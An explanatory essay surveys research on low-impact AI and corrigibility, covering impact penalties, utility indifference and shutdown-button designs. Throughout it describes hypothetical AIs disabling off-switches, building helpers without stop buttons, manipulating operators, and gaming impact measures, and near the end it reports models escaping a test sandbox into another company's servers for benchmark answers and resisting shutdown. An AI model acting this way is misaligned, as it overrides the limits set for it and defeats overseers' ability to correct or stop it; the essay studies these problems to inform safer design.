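Naiff and Goel give several reasons to think this is the easier problem. The measure has to be accurate mainly for small effects, since the AI should avoid all large ones regardless of their exact size. Designers can also err on the safe side, because an AI that overestimates its impact is only less useful. They can measure changes to things nobody values for their own sake, because those changes can indicate effects on things people do value. Few people care about the Moon itself, for example, but anything that made it disappear would also affect a lot that they care about. People also agree about the size of an effect more often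 than about its value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have considered the invasion of Poland a major event, though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. Where people disagree about size, designers can use the highest estimate.

But a measure of impact has to reflect what matters to people, not only physical size, as Naiff and Goel conclude from an example they take from Armstrong. In it, an AI calculates that its work has pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, and that this will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison. Designers may still have less to specify than a sovereign's builders would. They would have to say that human lives matter more than small shifts in an orbit, but not how to weigh one person's freedom against another's safety.

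Christiano doubted that low impact needed separate treatment. He argued that a machine that can learn what a big change is can use that concept to predict which changes people would consider important. If one big change in a hundred is important, the machine can give every big change at least a 1% chance of being important and ask people about it where necessary. Yudkowsky replied that people can check only so much. Ten checkers who each do four detailed and forty quick checks can cover 440 items a day. If the machine detects a catastrophic step but ranks it as the thousandth most worrying, the step goes ahead unchecked. He also wanted people to understand the low-impact rule, so that they could judge how it would work once the AI had new options.

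### Subtracting impact from the score

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall score as

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task and R is the impact penalty. R measures how far the world the AI expects to bring about differs from the world it would expect if it did nothing (the null action). The weight μ determines how much impact counts against success.

With invented numbers, Mickey's broom might compare its plans like this:

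| Plan | u | R | U if μ = 0.01 | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the cauldron and stop | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.9898 | 0.97 | −1.01 |
| Keep pouring | 0.999 | 0.4 | 0.995 | 0.599 | −39.001 |

If the weight μ on the impact penalty is 1, the broom fills the cauldron and stops. At 0.01, the penalty is too small to prevent the flood, and at 100, it is so large that the broom doesn't make even one trip to the well. Choosing μ becomes harder when the task itself is supposed to change the world.

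The formula also needs a ceiling on u. If every extra paperclip earned another point, the AI would accept any penalty in exchange for enough paperclips. With a ceiling of 1, no gain on the task can make up for a weighted penalty above 1. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want a task score with a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, and a penalty with no upper limit.

### What doing nothing means

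Measuring an AI's impact requires choosing a world to compare with the actual one. The simplest of the three options Naiff and Goel discuss is the world as it was when the AI started. But people and nature change the world too, and an AI that counts every change since then has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. If Mickey was asleep when the broom started, the broom would have a reason to keep him asleep.

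Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare against the world in which the AI was never switched on. They imagine that its start signal has to pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI compares what it expects given that the signal got through with what it would expect if the gas had blocked it. Its builders can make a blockage as unlikely as they want without affecting the comparison. They could also hide the AI in a sealed box, so that the sight of a working AI doesn't change how people behave.

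This baseline becomes a problem once the AI has had a large effect for any reason. Suppose it built a dam ten years ago and a town has since grown below it. In the world without the AI there is no dam, so the AI has a reason to remove it, regardless of the people who now depend on it. Naiff and Goel call this the offsetting problem.

The remaining choice is to compare each action with doing nothing from now on. The AI then has no reason to undo its past, but doing nothing can be a bad standard. A self-driving car that does nothing in a bend will crash, so steering safely round it counts as a large impact. The AI must also predict each action's delayed effects by imagining that it acts once and then stays idle until they show. And some undoing is useful, since a robot that opens the front door to fetch groceries should close it afterwards. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise, in which the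 AI compares a whole short plan with inaction over the same period. It would then have a reason to tidy up during the plan but not to reverse what it did years ago.

### Twenty billion questions

Once the AI has a world to compare with its own, it needs a measure of the distance between them. Adding up how far every atom moves gives the wrong answer in the orbit example, and the AI might discover that its idea of an atom was mistaken. Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal is coarse-graining, which means ignoring fine detail and describing each possible world by a list of millions or billions of varied facts. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange.

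Worlds that give the same values for every fact belong to the same cell. Even 300 yes-or-no facts would produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cells, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The AI then estimates how likely each cell is with and without it, and the penalty is the largest difference it finds:

R = max |P(cell | AI on) − P(cell | AI never on)|

Designers don't have to choose exactly the right facts in advance or measure them perfectly. The hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing at least some of them, and that evading billions of them at once is too difficult even for a very intelligent system. Designers must leave out facts that directly reveal whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use, but they can include the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share can't be distinguished from everyone else's.

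The exact formula can miss large changes. With so many cells, each one is extremely improbable, so R becomes large only if the AI makes one particular cell fairly likely. An AI could move the world into a different set of cells and still get a penalty close to zero, as long as it left the outcome very uncertain. Adding up the differences over all the cells would catch this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the measure. They also admit that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and set all the facts to the expected values, so the penalty has to stop it before it starts.

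Another of their proposals treats an undetectable effect as a small one. A person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace that anyone could ever find probably had very little impact. Similarly, one could measure an AI's impact by how much an ideal observer would need to know about the world fifty years from now to tell whether anyone had switched it on. An AI that had reorganised the planet would be obvious from a few facts, while one that had made some paperclips might be impossible to detect. Armstrong and Levinstein realised that an ideal observer with all the facts might always notice the AI, so their measure depends on how many facts the observer needs.

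### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong (2012) had already asked LessWrong readers for help with an earlier version of these ideas. Yudkowsky objected that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would end up using nanotechnology on a massive scale, because its existence would disturb the world in countless small ways and it would try to cancel every disturbance to return events to the course they would have taken without it. A huge penalty over the state of the world seemed to him a recipe for "something that will exert lots and lots of power".

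Christiano was also pessimistic about the approach, but he didn't think this objection worked. If the task score lies between 0 and 1 and the AI can always do nothing, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers therefore need a measure that reliably gives a worldwide nanotechnology project a penalty of at least 1 and gives some useful plan a smaller one. Christiano didn't think this was especially hard in simple cases.

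Yudkowsky answered with a story in which a researcher asks a boxed AI whether a computer program ever stops running, and it answers "YES". Seeing the answer makes the researcher sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and carefully destroys Florida in the way that most closely resembles a hurricane.

Christiano thought this confused causing a hurricane with making one more likely. Suppose a hurricane happens only if an odd number of a million tossed coins land heads. Turning over one coin always changes the result, but to anyone who can't see all the others, the chance of a hurricane is 50% before and after. The AI calculates its penalty from its own beliefs, so a sneeze with unforeseeable consequences would add almost nothing to that penalty.

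Another reader gave an example of consequences an AI can foresee. The AI is asked a question whose answer proves a theorem, and it predicts that the theorem will lead to new physics, then to a new source of energy, and so to large changes in society. Refusing to answer would be even worse, because it would show the researchers how important the answer was. Yudkowsky agreed that one such case was enough to make his point.

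An example with invented numbers shows why it is a serious problem for Christiano's reply. Suppose silence earns 0 for the task and carries a weighted penalty of 3, for a total of −3. Answering earns 1 and has a penalty of 2, for a total of −1. Seizing control and holding the world to its old course also earns 1, and if the AI does it well enough to keep the penalty to 0.5, the total is 0.5, the highest of the three. Christiano's limit on the penalty depends on doing nothing having no penalty, but here doing nothing has the largest penalty.

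Christiano proposed counting only changes outside the box during the next hour. When the hour was over, people would take out the answer and destroy everything else in the box. The AI would then have no reason to control what happened later, but also no reason to avoid causing later harm. He doubted that this could lead to a generally useful system. Another fix is to compare each action with doing nothing from now on. Inaction then counts as zero impact by definition, but this brings back the problem with the car in the bend.

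### Five ways to get the measure wrong

Some measures of impact fail because every act affects everything. Twitching a thumb very slightly changes its gravitational pull, which eventually moves atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If the impact measure R counts how many things an act influences, every act receives the maximum penalty, and a penalty that is the same for every plan can't change which plan the AI chooses. Designers might not notice this in time. A weak AI might believe that filling a cauldron affects only the water, the bucket and the floor, so it would seem careful. Once it understood physics better, the penalty would stop making any difference, perhaps when the AI was already too intelligent to shut down.

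Chaotic weather is a problem even for a measure that accounts for the size of effects. A small movement of air can determine where a hurricane forms months later. An AI penalized for the total distance that air molecules move will therefore receive about the same penalty for the weather whatever it does, which gives it little reason not to steer a hurricane somewhere useful. Armstrong and Levinstein would count only changes that the AI can predict. In their example, an AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this happens to decide a very close election. Nobody could have predicted that result from the choice of breakfast, so the choice shouldn't count as high impact.

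Whether a rule about predictable effects would stop an AI from releasing a poison when it doesn't know who will die depends on which facts the measure includes. A poison that kills a thousand people at random in a city of a million raises each person's chance of death by only 0.1 percentage points. But the AI can predict the total quite accurately, so a measure that includes the number of deaths would catch it.

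Some AIs would try to freeze the world, taking on vast projects only to get a low score for impact. If painting a car disturbs the air, and tomorrow's work will disturb it again, an AI that plans ahead could build a weather-control system as part of today's job so that its later actions have less effect. It might alter its programmers' brains so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. In the extreme case, it would spread through the galaxies to keep everything else as close as possible to its expected course.

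A low-impact AI could offset the benefits of its own task. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so a cure would noticeably lower the world's death rate. An AI that has to keep the death rate close to its expected value could cure cancer and then kill as many people as it had saved. Its designers might exempt all consequences of completing the task from the limit on impact, but then an AI that paints cars with self-replicating pink machines could let the machines go on replicating. To tell welcome consequences from unwelcome ones in general, the AI would need the values that low impact was supposed to replace, although operators might be able to permit a few specific effects.

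Finally, an impact penalty can fail when two AIs share a job and either would finish it if the other stopped. Each correctly calculates that if it did nothing, the world would end up almost the same, because the other would do the work. Both penalties are therefore close to zero, however much the two AIs change the world together. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the other's existence, but they regard this as a patch. They warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections to it, which may be well before the idea is safe.

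Operators could still use an imperfect measure to choose which effects to review. The AI would list the expected effects of its plan, largest first, and people would judge the ones at the top, so nobody would have to define which effects are acceptable. But the measure must never give a low rank to an effect that people would consider enormous, and the orbit example shows how easily this mistake can happen.

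### Attainable utility preservation

By 2018 researchers were trying a different kind of measure. Alexander Turner proposed looking at how much an action changes an AI's ability to achieve various goals, instead of listing facts about the world. Making one paperclip hardly affects what else the AI could do. Turning the planet into paperclips rules out most other projects, and seizing control of the planet makes almost every project easier. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, penalised both losses and gains in ability.

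Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli later published a version that Naiff and Goel write as

R(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the present situation, a is the action the AI is considering, and ∅ is doing nothing. The designers choose a set of extra goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the AI could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. The AI adds up how much the action would change these scores, then divides by what the scores would total if it did nothing now.

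In one of Turner's examples, an agent can paint a square or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its four extra goals are to have the square painted, to have it unpainted, to be in the closet and to be outside it. At first it could achieve any of them, so each has a value of 1. Painting the square rules out having it unpainted, so the penalty is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. Entering the closet rules out being outside and having the square painted, so the penalty is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If the agent's real task is to paint the square and the penalty has a weight of 2, painting scores 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Entering the closet scores 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1, so the agent paints the square and then does nothing.

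Turner's best-known early test used seven small grid worlds. In some, the agent had to reach its goal without breaking a vase or running over a dog. In another, it had to let a person eat some sushi, which an AI that tries to keep the world from changing might prevent. In the hardest, the agent would shut down after two turns unless it disabled its off-switch, and it could reach its goal only by staying on. An ordinary reward-seeking agent has a strong incentive to disable the switch.

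Turner's penalty reverses this because a switched-off agent can't achieve anything. In a worked example with three extra goals, the agent expects a 95% chance that a person will switch it off. Each goal is worth 0.05 if the agent does nothing and 1 if it disables the switch, an average change of 0.95. The 2018 version of the penalty divides this change by the effect of a small, harmless act, which Turner set at 0.5, so the penalty is 1.9. The task score can't exceed 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

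The version that planned ahead with a simulator did well in these tests. A simpler learning version had trouble with the dog and the off-switch, because it couldn't compare the results of waiting for more than one step. Turner expected the main rival measure, relative reachability, to handle the first six worlds but not the off-switch. Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues had designed that measure to penalise an agent only for making situations harder to reach, and staying switched on makes them easier to reach.

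Some researchers thought the result proved less than it seemed to, because nothing in the small world shows whether the off-switch is a person's attempt to stop the agent or just an obstacle the agent ought to remove. An agent that always avoids gaining ability will be wrong in one of those cases. Turner suspected that even random extra goals would work for a very capable AI, since power helps with nearly all of them. A critic expected random goals to depend mostly on things like the positions of air molecules, in which case the AI would be protecting the wrong things.

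The measure has a more basic loophole. It tracks what the agent itself can do, so the agent can build a second machine outside its control and let that machine gain the power instead. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's finding that this can defeat penalties for gaining ability but not penalties for losing it. The trick therefore doesn't defeat relative reachability, but that measure has a different problem, which is that a very powerful agent can do great damage and still be able to reach most of the situations it could reach before. Coarse-graining avoids the loophole because it measures the state of the world, regardless of who changed it.

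All these penalties also depend on the AI's own predictions. If it can alter its picture of the world so that a disastrous plan looks harmless, R falls but the real effects stay the same. Naiff and Goel think an AI has more incentive to do this than to tamper with its reward, because a false estimate of impact frees it to pursue its real goal, while a false reward doesn't help it achieve anything in the outside world. They suggest training a separate model on people's ratings of the impact of various actions, so that changes in the AI's view of the world don't change its measure of impact. They acknowledge that the AI might learn to exploit mistakes in that model instead.

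### An AI that went beyond its task

According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment in 2026 and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the benchmark they were being tested on. This closely resembles the broom's behaviour, because the models had a narrow job and breaking into another company's servers was a way to do it better.

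The blog Astral Codex Ten noted that OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails so that they wouldn't interfere with cybersecurity work. One reader argued that if those guardrails were separate filters, the incident could not show how strong they were. Another thought that just building a stronger container would be a mistake, because people can pick any lock with enough effort. The first reader is right that a test under these conditions can't show how often a model with its guardrails on would overstep. But the incident does show that a limited goal alone doesn't keep a capable model within its job.

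It is also a difficult case for a measure of impact. Copying a list of answers barely affects the air pressure in Dhaka or the Shanghai stock exchange, so a coarse-grained penalty might be tiny. Attainable utility preservation would be more likely to penalize the copying, because access to another company's servers makes many other goals easier. A plain ban on entering other people's computers would cover the case more directly than either measure, because people already know how to describe this kind of harm.

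## Why corrigibility became a requirement

MIRI's plan assumes that some part of the first system, perhaps the impact penalty or the task description, will be wrong, because its builders will be working on something new and in a hurry. They therefore need to be able to stop the system and change it. But a system that pursues a goal has a reason to prevent this, since it is less likely to reach that goal if it is switched off or given a different one. So MIRI required the first system to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction or shutdown by the people in charge and does not work against them.

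A bounded goal doesn't remove a system's reason to resist shutdown. Suppose Mickey's broom accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, and its ordinary plan has a 99% chance if nobody interferes. If there is also a 10% chance that Mickey will switch the broom off before it finishes, the ordinary plan's chance of success falls to 89% (0.9 × 0.99), which is below the threshold. Hiding the switch would raise it above 95% again. Many impact penalties wouldn't prevent this, because hiding a switch changes very little.

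MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, describes a sovereign as a system that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so it is safe to let it act even if it won't let people stop it. There would be no reason to make such a system corrigible, since stopping it could only interrupt something good. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* asks why anyone would want to reprogram a sovereign, and describes corrigible AI as the choice of programmers who admit that they won't get everything right the first time. *AGI Ruin* warns against mixing the two approaches, because someone might dismiss the difficulty of specifying values by assuming the AI will accept correction, then dismiss the difficulty of correction by assuming the AI will know what people want.

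### What the 2015 paper asked for

MIRI proposed corrigibility as a research topic in 2014, according to its later essay *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper for a workshop in Austin, Texas, wrote that a corrigible system must at least:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers
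- tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it changes itself or builds other systems

They thought failing to achieve this was reason enough to abandon a project. LessWrong's general article on the subject, also titled *Corrigibility*, leaves active help out of the basic requirement, because people might prefer a machine that stays passive during its own shutdown to one that acts on its own ideas about how to help.

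Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of penalizing the system for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. The system would still have an incentive to keep its goal, so it would search for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of "deception" happens to miss. Even if the search always failed, they would not want to run a program that would harm them if it succeeded. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. A better design would never have an incentive to deceive its programmers or block the button.

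### Adding 8 to shutdown

To make the problem precise, the paper studies an expected utility maximizer with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its utility function should satisfy five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
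4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose the broom values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 2, and Mickey is 50% likely to press the button. If the broom leaves the button alone, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it disables the button, it loses 1 in doing so but gets 9 for certain, so it disables the button. Mickey could raise the value of shutdown to 20, but then the broom would want him to press the button. If it couldn't reach the button, it might flood the workshop on purpose to alarm him into pressing it. Soares and colleagues proved in general that for any way of preventing a press that loses the system some value, there is a shutdown value low enough to make it worthwhile, and that for any such way of causing a press, there is one high enough.

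Between the two lies a value at which the broom doesn't care. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would just take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, unless it was indifferent to the explosion. The 2015 paper turned a variation on his idea into a formula:

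U = U_N if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f if someone presses it
f = E(U_N | not pressed) − E(U_S | pressed)

U_N is the score for the normal goal, U_S is the score for shutting down properly, and E means the expected value. With Mickey's numbers, f = 10 − 2 = 8. The broom now expects 10 whether or not Mickey presses the button, and disabling the button would leave it with 9. It therefore leaves the button alone and has no reason to provoke him into pressing it.

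The agent has to recalculate the correction, f, for each action it considers, rather than use a fixed value of 8. If the broom finds a better bucket and carrying on becomes worth 15, it again has a reason to avoid a shutdown worth 10. Once someone has pressed the button, f no longer depends on what the agent does next, so the agent shuts down as well as it can.

### Helpers without a button

This fixes the direct struggle over the button but leaves the fourth condition unmet. Suppose the broom is about to build a second broom. Leaving out the second broom's stop button would save a little work and raise the value of carrying on from 10 to 10.1. If Mickey then presses the first broom's button, the second keeps pouring, so the shutdown is worth −50 instead of 2. The correction becomes 10.1 − (−50) = 60.1, which brings the total after a press back up to 10.1. The broom therefore expects 10.1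 whether or not Mickey presses the button, which is more than 10, so it leaves out the second broom's button. The correction grows to cover any damage to the shutdown, however large. In the paper's example, an agent starting a construction project would accept no inconvenience to make its heavy machinery obey a stop command.

The agent also has an incentive to get its button pressed whenever it is unlucky. Before anyone presses the button, it behaves exactly like an ordinary maximizer that is certain nobody will press it. In another example from the paper, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. An agent that can't reach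 its button might do something destructive after every bad outcome so that people would press it.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* shows that a simpler design has a similar fault. The design gives fixed weights to the two cases, say 25% to the button being pressed and 75% to it not being pressed, whatever the real probabilities are. The agent can then buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

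Soares and colleagues thought the problem with the coin might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what its actions cause rather than what they are evidence for. They considered the missing buttons harder to fix because the compensation itself causes the problem. Armstrong's own version avoids it, but the agent still makes bad bets. It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into keeping its shutdown working. With no effort, it builds helpers without buttons, but with unlimited effort it may use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down, the same problem as with the overfilled cauldron.

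Laurent Orseau and Armstrong had more success with the narrower problem of keeping an agent from learning to avoid interruption. As Arbital explains, an agent that learns by Q-learning values each situation by the best action available, so being interrupted doesn't teach it to avoid interruption. An agent that uses SARSA, another standard method, learns from what actually happened and may come to avoid the places where people interrupt it, but a small change to the method corrects this. These results assume that the agent can't rewrite itself, so they don't cover successors.

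### What "off" should mean

All these proposals assume that U_S, the shutdown utility function, describes a safe shutdown. For a program on one computer that has hardly affected the outside world, saving its state and cutting the power may be enough. Soares and colleagues ask what should happen if the agent is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every crane at once might endanger people nearby, but taking the building down would require parts of the agent to keep running for days. A badly written shutdown goal could itself be dangerous. An agent trying to maximize its chance of staying off might first build another machine to stop anyone from switching it on again.

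Yudkowsky suggested "abortable" plans, which the system can convert into low-impact plans fairly quickly at any time. If the system is using tiny machines to paint cars, pressing the shutdown button has to stop the machines as well as the computer that designed them. The system must therefore build a way to stop into everything it makes and every stage of the plan. This comes closer to what operators need than a switch on one computer, but it depends on a good measure of impact.

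A pivotal act is a hard case for corrigibility because stopping it doesn't undo it, and stopping halfway could be worse than either finishing or never starting. Suppose a system is disabling the world's AI chips and its operators stop it after it has disabled a third of them. Even if the system shuts down perfectly, those chips stay broken, and the projects that own the other two thirds now have a reason to hurry and to hide. If the act was to scan and upload fifty researchers, the scans would still exist after the shutdown, and someone might steal them.

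The system might point this out, and it might be right. But a system with a hidden reason to continue would make the same argument, so the operators couldn't use the argument to tell which kind of system they had. A corrigible system has to stop either way, so the operators have to plan for an interruption before they begin. They could put design work, simulations and other reversible steps first, then review everything before a short irreversible stage. Burning chips one country at a time is a poor plan by this standard. Some acts may have no good stopping point once started, and for those a stop button is useful mainly during preparation.

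### Asking before acting

It is better to correct a plan before it starts. Yudkowsky's *Safe plan identification and verification* (2016) lists, among the problems of a task-directed AGI, how to let its user confirm through a series of questions that a plan is actually acceptable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Shutdown Problem* thinks the overhead would be trivial, because language models already understand instructions well and an AI built on one could briefly summarise its plan and ask for approval, especially before doing anything with a large impact.

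Asking for approval seems right for ordinary work, and it would catch many misunderstandings. But MIRI argues in its list that people can't check the plan for a pivotal act this way, because they need the AI for what it knows and they don't. If they could foresee every effect of its plan, it would be much weaker than they are in that field. That overstates the case somewhat, since people can often follow a step they would never have thought of. Still, Grace's objection to previews applies, because they are relying on the AI to tell them which steps matter. Asking for approval is a good safeguard if the AI is already honest with its operators, and a weak one otherwise.

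### An agent that understands it may be flawed

The button and the questions are separate precautions, and designers may forget others. The hard problem of corrigibility, as Yudkowsky called it, is to build an agent that sees itself as its makers do. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that believes it is incomplete, that its makers may have made mistakes in designing it, and that it would be dangerous for it to do anything large or strange without asking. If it calculates that an action is extraordinarily good, it should suspect the calculation and let people examine it.

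Making an agent uncertain about its goal doesn't make it corrigible. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that aims to maximize people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. When people protest, it may learn something and change the drug. It would still resist being switched off, because it doesn't consider that the whole goal might be a mistake. Arbital describes a more extreme case where the agent believes that the right goal depends on facts about its programmers. It might take them apart molecule by molecule to learn those facts, and then proceed with complete confidence. The programmers wanted to remain able to correct the agent, which matters more to them than any information it could extract.

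The hope is that this attitude has a simple core. Human values are full of detail, but aliens who wanted to build a correctable machine might want the same attitude from it as people do. An AI that knew it was prone to error and had to build another AI might want it too. Designers could therefore ask the AI to imagine that situation and learn from its own answers. An agent that had grasped the idea would add precautions its makers had overlooked, such as limiting its powers to what the job requires, to use Yudkowsky's example.

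Yudkowsky still wanted this only as a second line of defence, behind particular safeguards such as a suspend button. An AI might seem to have the right attitude while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider the same principle when it is more intelligent and draw an extreme conclusion. He didn't see how anyone could test for that well enough to rely on the AI's attitude.

By 2022 Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. *AGI Ruin* reports that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. Yudkowsky compares training a general reasoner to accept shutdown to teaching a machine correct arithmetic, except that 222 + 222 must equal 555. The exception might hold on the training problems, but it conflicts with everything else the machine knows about arithmetic and will probably break on unfamiliar problems.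 The analogy assumes that resisting shutdown follows from good reasoning as directly as 444 follows from 222 + 222. That is true for an agent that cares only about results in the world, but it is disputed whether a capable AI must be that kind of agent.

### Principles for a machine built in a hurry

In June 2022 some readers of *AGI Ruin* said that other people could have written it. Yudkowsky (2022) responded in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. He was writing a list of principles for a "Bounded Thing" that carries out a single task without destroying the world, and he challenged readers to write a better one before he published his. The list is part of an online novel and is set in the fictional world of dath ilan. A reader later reposted it as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. The people of dath ilan refuse to build a limited AI before they need one, but they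 work out the theory in advance so that they could build one quickly.

Several of the fifteen principles are familiar, including bounded tasks, mild optimization, low impact, off-switches in everything the system builds, and not modelling minds. The first is a moral rule, that the machine must not have conscious experiences. Others add new restrictions:

- Separate copies of the system carry out the stages of a job, and none looks beyond the end of its own stage.
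- A separate component checks whether a plan has long-range effects and answers only yes or no. The planner never uses the answers to improve its plans.
- Scores run from 0 to 1, and the system stops with an error if a possibility less likely than one in a million still seems to matter.
- The system thinks in concepts close to its operators' own, so that they can read its reasoning directly.
- Operators perform the crucial steps themselves wherever they can.
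- Designers list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden.
- The system learns only what its task requires and keeps subjects apart, so it doesn't think about its operators while designing a machine part.

The limits apply to every part of the system. For example, it may search for a strategy for at most five minutes, and must stop sooner if it finds one.

A sovereign would be built around human values, but the fictional builders would keep even a perfect description of those values out of a hurried system. A single error could make a machine that knows exactly what people value maximize the opposite, and a hostile superintelligence could threaten it with the outcomes it values least. The final principle concerns the hard problem of corrigibility, which the builders also leave out. They reason that anyone who can build something so deep and trust it should be building something better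 than a stopgap.

The principles are easier to state than to implement, as the list notes for low impact, and they can conflict. In reply to the challenge, one reader pointed out that a system can't avoid distant effects without reasoning about distant things, which another good rule would forbid. That reader proposed choosing tasks where the rules don't conflict, and having the system report an error and stop when they do. This approach is sensible for research, because the errors would teach people what they had misunderstood, but awkward in an emergency, because the system might do nothing useful at first.

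Christiano thought a list was the wrong approach. In his reply, he imagined someone breaking a valuable vase while cleaning your house. The cleaner could tell you, clear up the pieces without mentioning it, hide the evidence badly, or buy an identical vase and tell elaborate lies. You might rate these responses lower as they become less honest, except for the last, which you would rate highest because you would never discover the deception. Christiano saw this as a sign that correctable and uncorrectable behaviour are different in kind, with a gap between them where people notice something wrong and object. A machine might then learn the difference without a precise definition of every form of manipulation.

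Christiano didn't claim to know how to keep a system on the honest side. Another reader doubted that the gap between honesty and successful deception would remain when a system has millions of possible actions, since it might find a series of actions that never looks wrong. Christiano's picture fits crude lies better than slow persuasion, where each small step may earn a good rating. But it weakens the claim that corrigibility must be a list of unrelated exceptions, and it suggests measuring whether people's ratings fall before a deception succeeds.

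### Indifference to time, and obedience as the only goal

Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, partly does so. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers a good ten days to a bad ten days, but has no preference between running for ten days and running for one. He proves that, together with some other conditions, this makes the agent maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of time is.

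Suppose an agent would achieve 1 in a day or 10 in ten days, and people are 90% likely to shut it down after the first day. Resisting would reduce that chance to 10% but cost 0.1 however long the agent ran:

| | Achieved if it runs one day | Achieved if it runs ten days | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 1 | 10 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 9.9 = 9.0 |

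An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown, but Thornley's agent accepts it. The agent only compares outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, and resisting makes the outcome worse whether it runs for one day or ten. It can still be useful because it tries to do as well as possible in whatever time it has.

This is an advance on the 2015 attempts because it gives designers something definite to train and a proof of what follows from it. But it covers only part of corrigibility. The agent is indifferent to being shut down, but it may not be indifferent to other obstacles, such as a person standing where it wants to build a factory. And because it ignores the probability of an early shutdown, designers also have to rule out the lottery ticket trick, in which an agent arranges to be shut down whenever the ticket loses.

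*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes further by proposing an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped its operators' control and reached its off-button, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone, and the shutdown would warn people about its new abilities. The danger, as with Mickey's broom when shutdown is worth 20, is that the AI may threaten people to make them press the button. The paper treats this problem as less serious than Soares and colleagues did. When a reply to Yudkowsky's challenge suggested an AI that wants not to exist, readers also objected that a powerful one might destroy its makers so that they could never build it again.

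Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues for an AI that defers entirely to its operators, has no views about how the world should be, and doesn't mind being modified or shut down. Harms expects any larger ambition, even one people agree with, to become distorted as the AI improves itself and eventually lead to a violent takeover. He thinks that even an AI that knew what its operator wanted deep down shouldn't pursue it without being told to.

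This would remove the tension between the paper's fourth and fifth conditions. The broom fills the cauldron only because Mickey asked, so it gains nothing by building a helper he can't stop. But the strategy relies completely on the attitude that Yudkowsky wanted to keep as a second line of defence, and the AI's actions are then only as good as its operators' orders. Harms says no AI company is working on the strategy.

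### Present models and developers' rules

Today's models generally accept shutdown when people clearly tell them to, though in some experiments models have interfered with shutdown to finish a task. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* takes this compliance as evidence against MIRI. The commenter quotes an Arbital page which predicted that incentives to resist would appear once an AI understood that it was an AI, running on a computer and surrounded by programmers whose behaviour it could predict. Models can now describe their situation in these terms, and most still comply.

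That counts against the idea that resistance appears as soon as a system understands its position. *AGI Ruin* allows for resistance to appear later, since it says that many of the arguments for resisting may occur to an AI only at high levels of intelligence. The prediction is hard to refute in advance, but it would become much less plausible if models kept accepting shutdown as they took on longer and more valuable jobs, including when resistance would be easy and nobody seemed to be watching.

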